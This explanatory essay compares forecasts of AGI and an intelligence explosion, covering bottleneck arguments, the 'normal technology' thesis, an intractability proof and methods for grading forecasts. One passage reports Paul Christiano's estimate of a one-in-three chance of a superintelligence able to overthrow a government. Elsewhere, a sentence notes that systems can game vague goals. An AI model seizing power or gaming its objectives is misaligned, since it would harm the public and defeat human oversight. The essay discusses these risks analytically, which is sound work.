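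Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that AI research can escape such limits soon. He debated Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast on 27 November 2026. Erdil disagrees with those who expect superintelligence soon mainly about the "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps improving itself with a fixed supply of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. In that scenario, the loop would have to run for a long time before it stalled, and might produce ten years of progress in six months.

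That would be a twentyfold speedup. By Amdahl's law, AI would have to speed up more than 95% of the work to achieve it, no matter how fast it did that part.

Erdil said the evidence was not strong enough to make this likely, and gave it a 10–20% chance over the next three years. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, summarizes Erdil's position as about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040.

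If the two figures refer to roughly the same event, Erdil gives it about a 20% chance in the next two years and another 30% over the following eleven or so. The chance per year would then fall from about 10% now to less than 3% in the 2030s, which is an unusual forecast. It would make sense for someone who thinks that self-improvement will either take off soon or run into bottlenecks that take many years to clear. But full automation may be the harder of the two events, so this is only a rough reading of his views.

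One possible bottleneck is the supply of chips for experiments. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), by James Tillman and Tom Davidson, discusses improvements that help only at large scale, such as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and "mixture of experts", which uses only part of a model for each input. An AI researcher who can run only small experiments might test an idea like these, see no benefit and discard it. A company with enough chips for ten large tests a year can't run more by employing a million AI researchers.

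Davidson does not think an intelligence explosion would stop for lack of data, or because AI excelled in the laboratory but not in the real world. Kokotajlo thinks AI companies are close to automating the whole research process, and puts the chance that they do so in 2027 at slightly better than even. He expects progress to speed up a lot after that, though he is less certain.

Amdahl's law also partly supports Kokotajlo's side, because the limit on speedup rises as AI learns to do the remaining work. If AI goes from doing 90% of the job to 95%, the maximum speedup doubles from 10 to 20 times. Even a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of progress into a year. Bottlenecks are a good reason to doubt an almost instant explosion, but a weaker reason to expect progress to continue at its present pace.

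Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%. He and Erdil agreed that their probabilities were not hugely different, and that either one is high enough for society to need a serious plan.

### Why Patel changed his mind

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He expected it to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

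As evidence, he said that AI already seemed to be speeding up research at the leading companies, as METR had just concluded about Anthropic. He also cited the heaviest 10% of AI users among OpenAI's researchers, who went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. He added Anthropic's report that its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

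The breakthroughs in mathematics also influenced Patel, who thinks the same abilities will be even more useful in AI research. Mathematicians care about many conjectures mainly because working on them may lead to new concepts, while AI companies mostly want to know whether a new training method works, even if nobody understands why. A system that persistently tries combinations of known ideas would therefore be very valuable to them. Patel's example is the transformer. Researchers already knew about attention, its central mechanism, and his friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

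Cindy Wu objected on X that someone has to define a metric before there can be progress on it. Wu thinks most of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into ones a system can pursue without gaming them. Patel replied that AI research already has good metrics, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also cited a study he had funded, which compared datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. But the data had improved mainly through filtering and artificial text, which AI researchers can produce without experts from other fields.

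The metrics are less reliable than Patel suggests. Most of the improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 did not show up in prediction loss. Leading models can already learn the short games in ARC-AGI-3 about as efficiently as people, but Patel still considers them worse than people at most things.

Even when an answer can be checked, checking it may take a lot of computing power. A computer can verify a proof with little, but testing a method that helps only large models may require a large training run. Patel makes a good case that AI research gives clearer feedback than most jobs do, but a weaker one that the feedback will come fast enough, and take little enough computing power, to allow a decade of progress in one year.

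Whether an explosion happens before 2029 will provide only limited evidence about who was right. Erdil gives about an 80% chance that none happens by then, and Kokotajlo gives less than 50%. The absence of an explosion would therefore favor Erdil by a factor of at least 1.6 (0.8/0.5), while an explosion would favor Kokotajlo by at least 2.5 (0.5/0.2).

Research speed could settle more of the question sooner. If progress became more than ten times as fast while companies added chips at their usual rate, the bottleneck argument would be wrong. If AI did nearly all the coding and ran nearly all the experiments, but progress stayed at two or three times its old pace, the argument would look very strong. For 2027, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any game on Steam, an online game store, and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

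### Adoption as the slow step

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even if Kokotajlo is right and AI research takes off, the rest of the world would still change slowly, because a technology affects society only when people use it. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they do not mean unimportant.

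*AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, separates the invention of AI methods, the development of products that use them, and the adoption of those products by people and organizations. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. They titled a follow-up essay *AGI is not a milestone*. On this view, a date for AGI would mark progress in methods but would be little help in predicting when hospitals, courts or factories will work differently.

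Suppose, for example, that a new drug takes four years to discover and six years to test on patients. If AI made discovery instant, the drug would still take six years, so the whole process would be only 1.7 times as fast. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to society instead of a laboratory. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are a bottleneck, but think people should then ask how to make them faster.

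In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor restated the thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They argued that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system, so AI could not overcome them just by improving its own design. They cited Kokotajlo's forecasting record as evidence that capabilities and effects are different things. The technical predictions in his 2021 essay about what 2026 would look like were remarkably accurate, but its predictions about society mostly got even the direction of change wrong, as he later acknowledged. This is good evidence that correctly predicting when a technology will arrive is not enough to know what its effects will be, but it doesn't show that those effects will be slow.

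In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their conclusions would hold even if AI improved itself. By July 2026, Narayanan had made an explicit exception. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul, he defended the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", for example through recursive self-improvement (Narayanan, 2026). He said that people should take recursive self-improvement seriously, but he still held that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

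In November, Narayanan, Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani announced a research organization, STABL, to study the bottlenecks between AI's capabilities and its effects. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also plan to measure progress toward recursive self-improvement with repeated tests on long, messy tasks, since most existing tests use tasks that a computer can check. They now agree with the forecasters more than the phrase "normal technology" suggests, and disagree mainly about what would follow a breakthrough.

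Some people reply that a superintelligence could remove the bottlenecks itself, for example by running new companies that replace those slow to reorganize. Kapoor and colleagues object that people who argue this way often ignore regulation and politics. They point to self-driving cars, which face resistance despite being, in their view, safer than human drivers.

A more serious reply is that some dangers do not depend on wide adoption. Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, which works on AI safety, and recently joined OpenAI's board. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports Christiano's estimate that, without a slowdown, there is a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. Christiano thinks even a system trained entirely inside a data center could be capable enough to do this.

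Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI's benefits and risks appear when people deploy it, not when they develop it. But an AI company that uses its own model for research is developing and deploying AI at the same time. Adoption inside such a company can be very fast, as the growth in OpenAI's internal use shows. The date of AGI may therefore matter a great deal to someone worried about losing control of AI, even if it matters little to someone planning for changes in medicine or office work.

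This view's prediction that AI's large effects will take decades would be wrong if AI changed most jobs, or sped up economic growth several times over, within two or three years of automating AI research. The underlying framework is much harder to test. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor called it a very weak claim about how technology affects society, separate from any particular effect, and noted that many readers found it almost tautological.

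### A claimed proof that learning cannot work

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues make the most sweeping argument, that learning human-like thought from data is computationally intractable. They accept that human thought may be a kind of computation, but argue that the work needed to learn it grows so quickly with the size of the problem that no realistic amount of computing power would be enough.

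For illustration, if a system's work doubled with each extra word of a conversation, a 100-word conversation would take about 10^30 steps. That is more than ten thousand times the number of calculations used to train most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026.

The theorem makes generous assumptions about what an engineer can do, so that the result does not depend on the faults of any particular method:

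- The engineer can use any learning method and can collect error-free examples of how people behave in different situations.
- The method must run in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.
- The result must be a program of limited length that chooses suitable behavior somewhat more often than random guessing would.
- The examples can follow any statistical pattern.
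- No fast method, even one that uses randomness, can solve every problem in a large class called NP. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it.

The proof starts from a problem that researchers already know to be hard. Someone receives a stream of examples, each with a yes-or-no label. Either a short program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to find out which is true.

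A fast method for learning human-like behavior from any examples could solve this problem. The engineer would give the method the stream and check whether the resulting program did better than chance. Since no fast solution should exist, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such learning method exists either. They call the AI systems that companies can build in the near future "decoys".

Michael Guerzhoy's reply, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), objects to the assumption that the examples can follow any pattern. The theorem shows that no fast method can learn every pattern, but an engineer's method only has to learn the patterns in human behavior, which may be much easier.

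Guerzhoy sees two barriers to repairing the proof. Someone would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to show that human behavior includes the hard cases. They would also have to account for a learning system's biases, its tendency to find some patterns more easily than others. A system whose biases suit human behavior could learn that behavior and still fail at most other things.

Guerzhoy's objection is convincing. Engineers regularly solve large practical versions of problems that are intractable in general, such as checking whether a chip design meets its logical requirements. The theorem also sets a low standard for success, so ordinary evidence can count against it. OpenAI's recent models typically give the correct next piece of text a probability of almost 50%, out of well over a hundred thousand possibilities. Writing is only part of human behavior, but a large part, and systems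 have learned to predict it far better than chance with a feasible amount of computing power.

If the argument applies to real AI, trained systems should stop becoming more human-like as situations get longer and more varied, even with much more data and computing power. A system that kept up with people through months of unfamiliar work would be evidence against the argument. Van Rooij and colleagues could still call that system a decoy, so a fair test would need the definition of "human-like" that Guerzhoy asks for, written before anyone sees the results.

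## Comparing and grading forecasts that use different definitions

In October 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told Ben Cohen of *The Wall Street Journal* that AGI was two to three years away, according to InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026). Five months earlier, the median expert on the LEAP panel had put it in 2050. Readers need to know what each was forecasting before they can judge how far the two disagree.

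### Lining up two dates

Five questions about each forecast clear up most of the confusion.

1. What is the event? Hassabis means a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, as 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) reports. The panel's definition covers only non-physical work.
2. Who decides whether it has happened? A majority of the panel decides for the panel's AGI. Hassabis has named no judge, but Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, describes his "Einstein Test", which would train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity. Hardly any human could pass this test, so it sets a much higher standard than his definition suggests.
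3. What does the forecast assume? The panel's date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, while some other forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.
4. When did the forecaster make it? Anthropic's Dario Amodei also said "two to three years", about AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks, but he said it in January 2025. His window runs from early 2027 to early 2028, and Hassabis's from late 2028 to late 2029.
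5. What kind of number is it? It could be a most likely year, a median, a range or a probability for one date. Hassabis gave a range without a probability, so he might think AGI has a 50% chance of arriving in that window, or a 90% chance.

The next step is to convert both forecasts, as far as possible, into the probability of the same event by the same date under the same assumptions. Any remaining difference is a disagreement about how likely that event is.

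The fourth question also helps show whether someone has changed their mind. In April, Hassabis thought AGI was very likely within five years. In May, Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reported that he thought it could take four years or less, and in June he said three to five. The June window ran from mid-2029 to mid-2031. By October, the near end had moved about eight months earlier and the far end about twenty months earlier. An unchanged forecast would have kept the same calendar dates, so this was a real change. Kanchwala notes that other outlets give different figures for early 2026, so the full sequence of his forecasts is uncertain.

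### The main forecasts of 2026

The State of AI Report is an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich and the firm Air Street Capital. Its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists nine predictions, one of which reads, in full, "AGI 2027," with no definition of AGI and no test for it.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, defining it as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The table lists these forecasts with others from earlier sections, in the order people made them.

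| Forecaster and date | Event | Judge | Assumption | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, April–May | Beats 90th-percentile professionals at 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost | Majority of the panel | AGI arrives before 2100 (80% chance) | Median 2050 (superforecasters: 2047) |
| Scott Alexander, 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | None known | None known | 25% by 2027 |
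| State of AI Report, October | "AGI", undefined | Its own authors | None stated | "2027" |
| Demis Hassabis, October | All human cognitive abilities | None named | None known | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | SAR | None named | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | TED-AI | None named | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 |
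| Ege Erdil, November | Full automation | None known | None known | Median 2040 |
| Metaculus users, early December | One system that passes several tests, including a long Turing test | Metaculus, by written criteria | None, but the system must be public | Median April 2030 |

Only the LEAP panel and Metaculus have both a detailed definition and someone to apply it. People will therefore be able to grade their forecasts eventually, though this doesn't make the forecasts more accurate.

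A forecast that doesn't define AGI can make a disagreement look clearer than it is. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Gary Marcus predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027, which seems to contradict Benaich's "AGI 2027". But if a system at the end of 2027 does most office work well and still can't learn a new job, both could reasonably say they were right.

Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* separates the year when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs from the year when it actually does half of them, and calls the time between them the "diffusion gap". Alexander's 25% applies to the first of these, so quoting it as a forecast about employment ignores the gap.

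### Why TED-AI comes decades before the panel's AGI

The largest conflict in the table is between the panel and Lifland and colleagues. The panel gives the later date, even though its AGI is in most respects easier to achieve than Lifland and colleagues' TED-AI. TED-AI has to match or beat top experts at virtually all mental tasks, while the panel's AGI only has to beat someone at the 90th percentile and can leave out a tenth of the tasks in each job.

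The panel's definition is stricter in a few ways. Its AGI must cover every mainly non-physical occupation, be on sale, stay within the cost limit and win a vote. These requirements could delay the date, but probably not by decades. *State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that reaching a fixed benchmark score becomes about 13 times cheaper each year. If the first TED-AI cost 100 times as much as human labor, its cost would have to fall 20-fold to meet the panel's limit, which would take about 14 months at that rate. If a company then took another year to put it on sale and the panel took two more to agree, a TED-AI that arrived at the start of 2028 would become the panel's AGI in early 2032. A single occupation that AI still couldn't do might cause a longer delay, though it is hard to see why that would last another 18 years if AI already outperformed top experts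 at nearly everything else.

The different assumptions don't close the gap either. Without the assumption that AGI comes this century, the panel's answers imply roughly a 20% chance by the end of 2039. Lifland and colleagues give TED-AI at least 35% before 2028 if nobody slows AI down. Suppose a deliberate slowdown would always push TED-AI past that date. Their overall chance would then be

P(TED-AI before 2028) = (1 − chance of a slowdown) × 0.35

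The chance of a slowdown would have to be 43% for this to fall to 20%, or 60% starting from the middle of their range, 50%. Even then, they would be giving the same probability as the panel, but for a date twelve years earlier.

Three explanations remain, and the easiest to measure is the six months between the two forecasts. METR's assessment of Anthropic came out in November, so the panelists could not have known about it in spring. But most of the gap already existed in January 2026. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI was then December 2030 and Lifland's was January 2035, 15 to 19 years before the panel's 2050. The November forecast of around a 50% chance before 2028 puts the median near the start of that year, some 22 years before 2050. The forecasters' changes during 2026 therefore account for about three to seven years of the gap. Some of that may come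 from their decision in August to start assuming no slowdown. The panel may also have moved its forecast earlier since spring, which would make the current gap smaller.

Forecasts may also differ because of who was answering. Profession seems to matter little, since *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* found no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, people in industry and people in policy. Belonging to a community that thinks a lot about when AGI will arrive may matter more. Lifland's own median was 2060 in 2021, when he discounted the views of people in AI safety because he thought early dates had drawn them to the field. It was about 2050 in July 2022, the same year the panel gives now, and 2035 by mid-2024. He says he has forgotten exactly why he changed it in 2024, but that it was partly from spending time around people who expected AGI sooner. He may have learned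 from people who were following the evidence closely, or simply absorbed the mood of the group.

The remaining difference is the expected pace of progress, which the panel seems to have expected to slow sharply and Kokotajlo did not. The median expert told the Forecasting Research Institute that METR's 80% time horizon would be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and would reach eight hours by 2030. Going from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 in December implies a doubling time of about seven months, but going from there to eight hours by the middle of 2030 implies one of almost three years. These medians come from separate questions, so no single expert need have expected exactly this. Kokotajlo was using a doubling time of four months that same spring.

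People can also agree about the benchmarks and still give very different dates. Epoch AI points out that a crucial difference between Lifland and Erdil is that Erdil considers benchmarks weaker evidence of progress toward general AI, which is why his dates are later. A faster rise in time horizons would change the mind of someone who expected a slowdown, but it would persuade Erdil much less.

### How Kokotajlo's AGI date became 2034

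Voss wrote in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (12 October 2026) that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034. The same article later gives 2034 as the date for superintelligence.

The second version fits the coverage from the start of the year. TechCentral.ie reported a forecast of AI coding on its own in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, so the 2034 date was not for AGI. In January, the *Guardian* ran an influential story about the delay, which also appeared in the Irish Examiner as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*.

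According to the AI Futures Project, the date also came from Lifland's settings, which its website used by default, and several newspapers mistook it for Kokotajlo's view. The starting point was wrong too, because 2027 had been Kokotajlo's most likely year, not his median. By October the comparison was out of date, because the AI Futures Project had reported earlier dates from him in April and again in August.

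All of these mistakes exaggerate the delay, and together they turn about two and a half years, most of which Kokotajlo had since reversed, into seven. Checking which milestone the figure referred to, and when he gave it, would have caught the two worst errors.

Corrections spread less widely than headlines. In a comment on its own post, the AI Futures Project says that it wrote in January to each of the publications involved. One replied and denied that its article contained any errors.

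### AI 2027 against what happened

The main event forecast in *AI 2027* can't be graded yet, but the scenario also made many smaller predictions about 2025, which Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored in February in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. For each quantity, they estimated the pace of actual progress relative to the scenario, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. Overall, progress was at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. They later added that data up to July 2026 pointed to about 75%.

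| Quantity | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding test (72% at the start) | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| OpenAI's valuation (from $300 billion in April 2025) | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Two different curves | 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace |

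The last row has two results because the graph published with the scenario contained an error. Progress was slightly ahead of the curve the team says its model should have produced, and well behind the published curve. The overall grade also depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 58% to 66% by grouping the predictions into categories. Treating each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they consider this a worse measure.

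A pace can be turned into dates by dividing the scenario's timeline by it. In the scenario, published in April 2025, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those months stretch to 32 and 51, so the same events would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, as Lifland and Kokotajlo report. At 75%, they would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. In February, after allowing for an expected slowdown in the growth of computing power and staff, the two forecasters got mid-2028 to mid-2030.

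A critic quoted on Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflects benchmarks and data centers. The speedup of AI research by AI matters most to the scenario, and by the team's own estimate it was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. This criticism was strong at the time, but in November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's assessment that the speedup was five months ahead of the scenario. Few quantities go from far behind to well ahead in nine months, and some of the change probably reflects how hard the speedup is to measure. I would not put much weight on either figure alone.

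When *AI 2027* came out, Astral Codex Ten suggested reading it as something like an 80th-percentile fast scenario. On that reading, the team gave an 80% chance that events would move more slowly than the story, so 65% or 75% of the story's pace is about what they should have expected.

The 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which also forecast AGI by 2027, has had a similar check. A scorecard on the EA Forum, *Situational Awareness* (2026), rated three of the essay's major predictions as on track, two as still open and two as too early to grade. It rated one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong. It also lists the evidence that would change each verdict.

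### What a hit rate measures

The State of AI Report has graded its own predictions every year since 2018. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses (State of AI Report, 2026). The hit rate is 48%, or 57% with half credit for those that were partly right. The predictions from 2025 did worse than most, with two hits, five partly right and three misses.

Benaich's team grades its own predictions, but it publishes a reason for every verdict, so outsiders can disagree. Some verdicts are generous. In 2020 the team predicted that someone would build a language model with 10 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and it counted this as correct because Microsoft demonstrated training at that scale. Other verdicts are strict. The team counted its prediction that a single training run would cost more than $1 billion as a miss because this hadn't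 happened within the year. The team says bad timing is the most common fault in its misses, ahead of getting the direction wrong.

Marcus did far better by his own count, with 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 correct. This doesn't show that he is twice as good a forecaster, because people can greatly raise or lower their hit rates by choosing which questions to answer. His list included claims that known weaknesses would persist for another year, which is often a safe prediction, while the State of AI Report deliberately picks unusual events.

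Readers also can't tell from the 48% success rate whether the State of AI Report is overconfident, because it gives no probabilities for its predictions. Its 33 correct predictions out of 69 are close to what Benaich's team should have expected if it gave each an even chance, but well short of the roughly 55 it should have expected if it gave each an 80% chance.

"AGI 2027" will be harder to grade than any of these. Under the team's own rules, a prediction needs a named event, a threshold and a deadline, and this one has no threshold. Its deadline is also slightly unclear, because the predictions are meant to cover about twelve months from October 2026 and the next report may come out before 2027 ends. Two nearby predictions on the list would be more informative about general AI, and either could fail in a way that everyone would recognize. One is that an agent will learn enough from a month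 of working for customers to fail half as often on unfamiliar tasks, without any change to its underlying model. The other is that an autonomous AI team will beat human-led research on models, given equal time and computing power.

### The expert panel and the Riemann hypothesis

The LEAP panel's forecasts can be graded better because they include probabilities. Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts in August and September 2025 how likely AI was to solve, or substantially assist in solving, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. The median expert gave this a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

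In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI's systems had already solved another, the Navier–Stokes problem.

Whether the Riemann proof counts depends on each forecast's rules. The panel's wording allows human help, so Alpöge's guidance does not disqualify the proof. Some panelists thought the prize itself had to be awarded, which its rules allow only two years or more after publication. On that reading, the proof could not count before late 2028, too late for the 2027 deadline but in time for the others. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) is stricter, requiring the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. The Riemann proof probably fails the independence requirement.

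Suppose it does count for the panel. A common way to grade a probability is the Brier score,

(probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The experts disagreed widely, so their scores do too:

| Deadline | Lower quartile of experts | Median expert | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
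| By 2030 | 10%, score 0.81 | 20%, score 0.64 | 50%, score 0.25 |
| By 2040 | 30%, score 0.49 | 60%, score 0.16 | 81%, score 0.04 |

The 60% forecast looks good here, but one outcome can't show that 60% was right, because an event with an 80% chance would also probably happen. The outcome also can't show that the 10% forecast for 2027 was wrong, because one in ten such events should happen.

A single outcome can shift trust between forecasters. Suppose a rival had given the proof a 50% chance of arriving by 2027, while the panel gave it 10%. The rival gave five times the probability to what happened, so a reader who had trusted both equally should now favor the rival by five to one. A reader who had trusted the panel nine times as much should still favor the panel, by nine to five.

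The panel's median forecast for the best score on the main part of FrontierMath in 2030 was 75%, but GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier in September 2026. The time-horizon forecasts also look too slow, and not only the one for the end of 2026. If the best 50% horizon is now about a work week, the 80% horizon may already be near eight hours, which the experts expected in 2030, superforecasters in 2028 and the public in 2037.

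If each of these three surprises had a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of all three would be one in a thousand. But the same burst of progress in 2026 produced them all, so they are closer to one large surprise than to three independent ones. Forecasters have also overestimated progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo cite a survey in which people expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%.

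The results that surprised the panel were all in mathematics and software, where a computer can often check the answer. They are good evidence that the panel expected progress on that kind of work too late. They are much weaker evidence about the office job whose output is hardest to check, and the arrival of AGI as the panel defines it could depend on that job.
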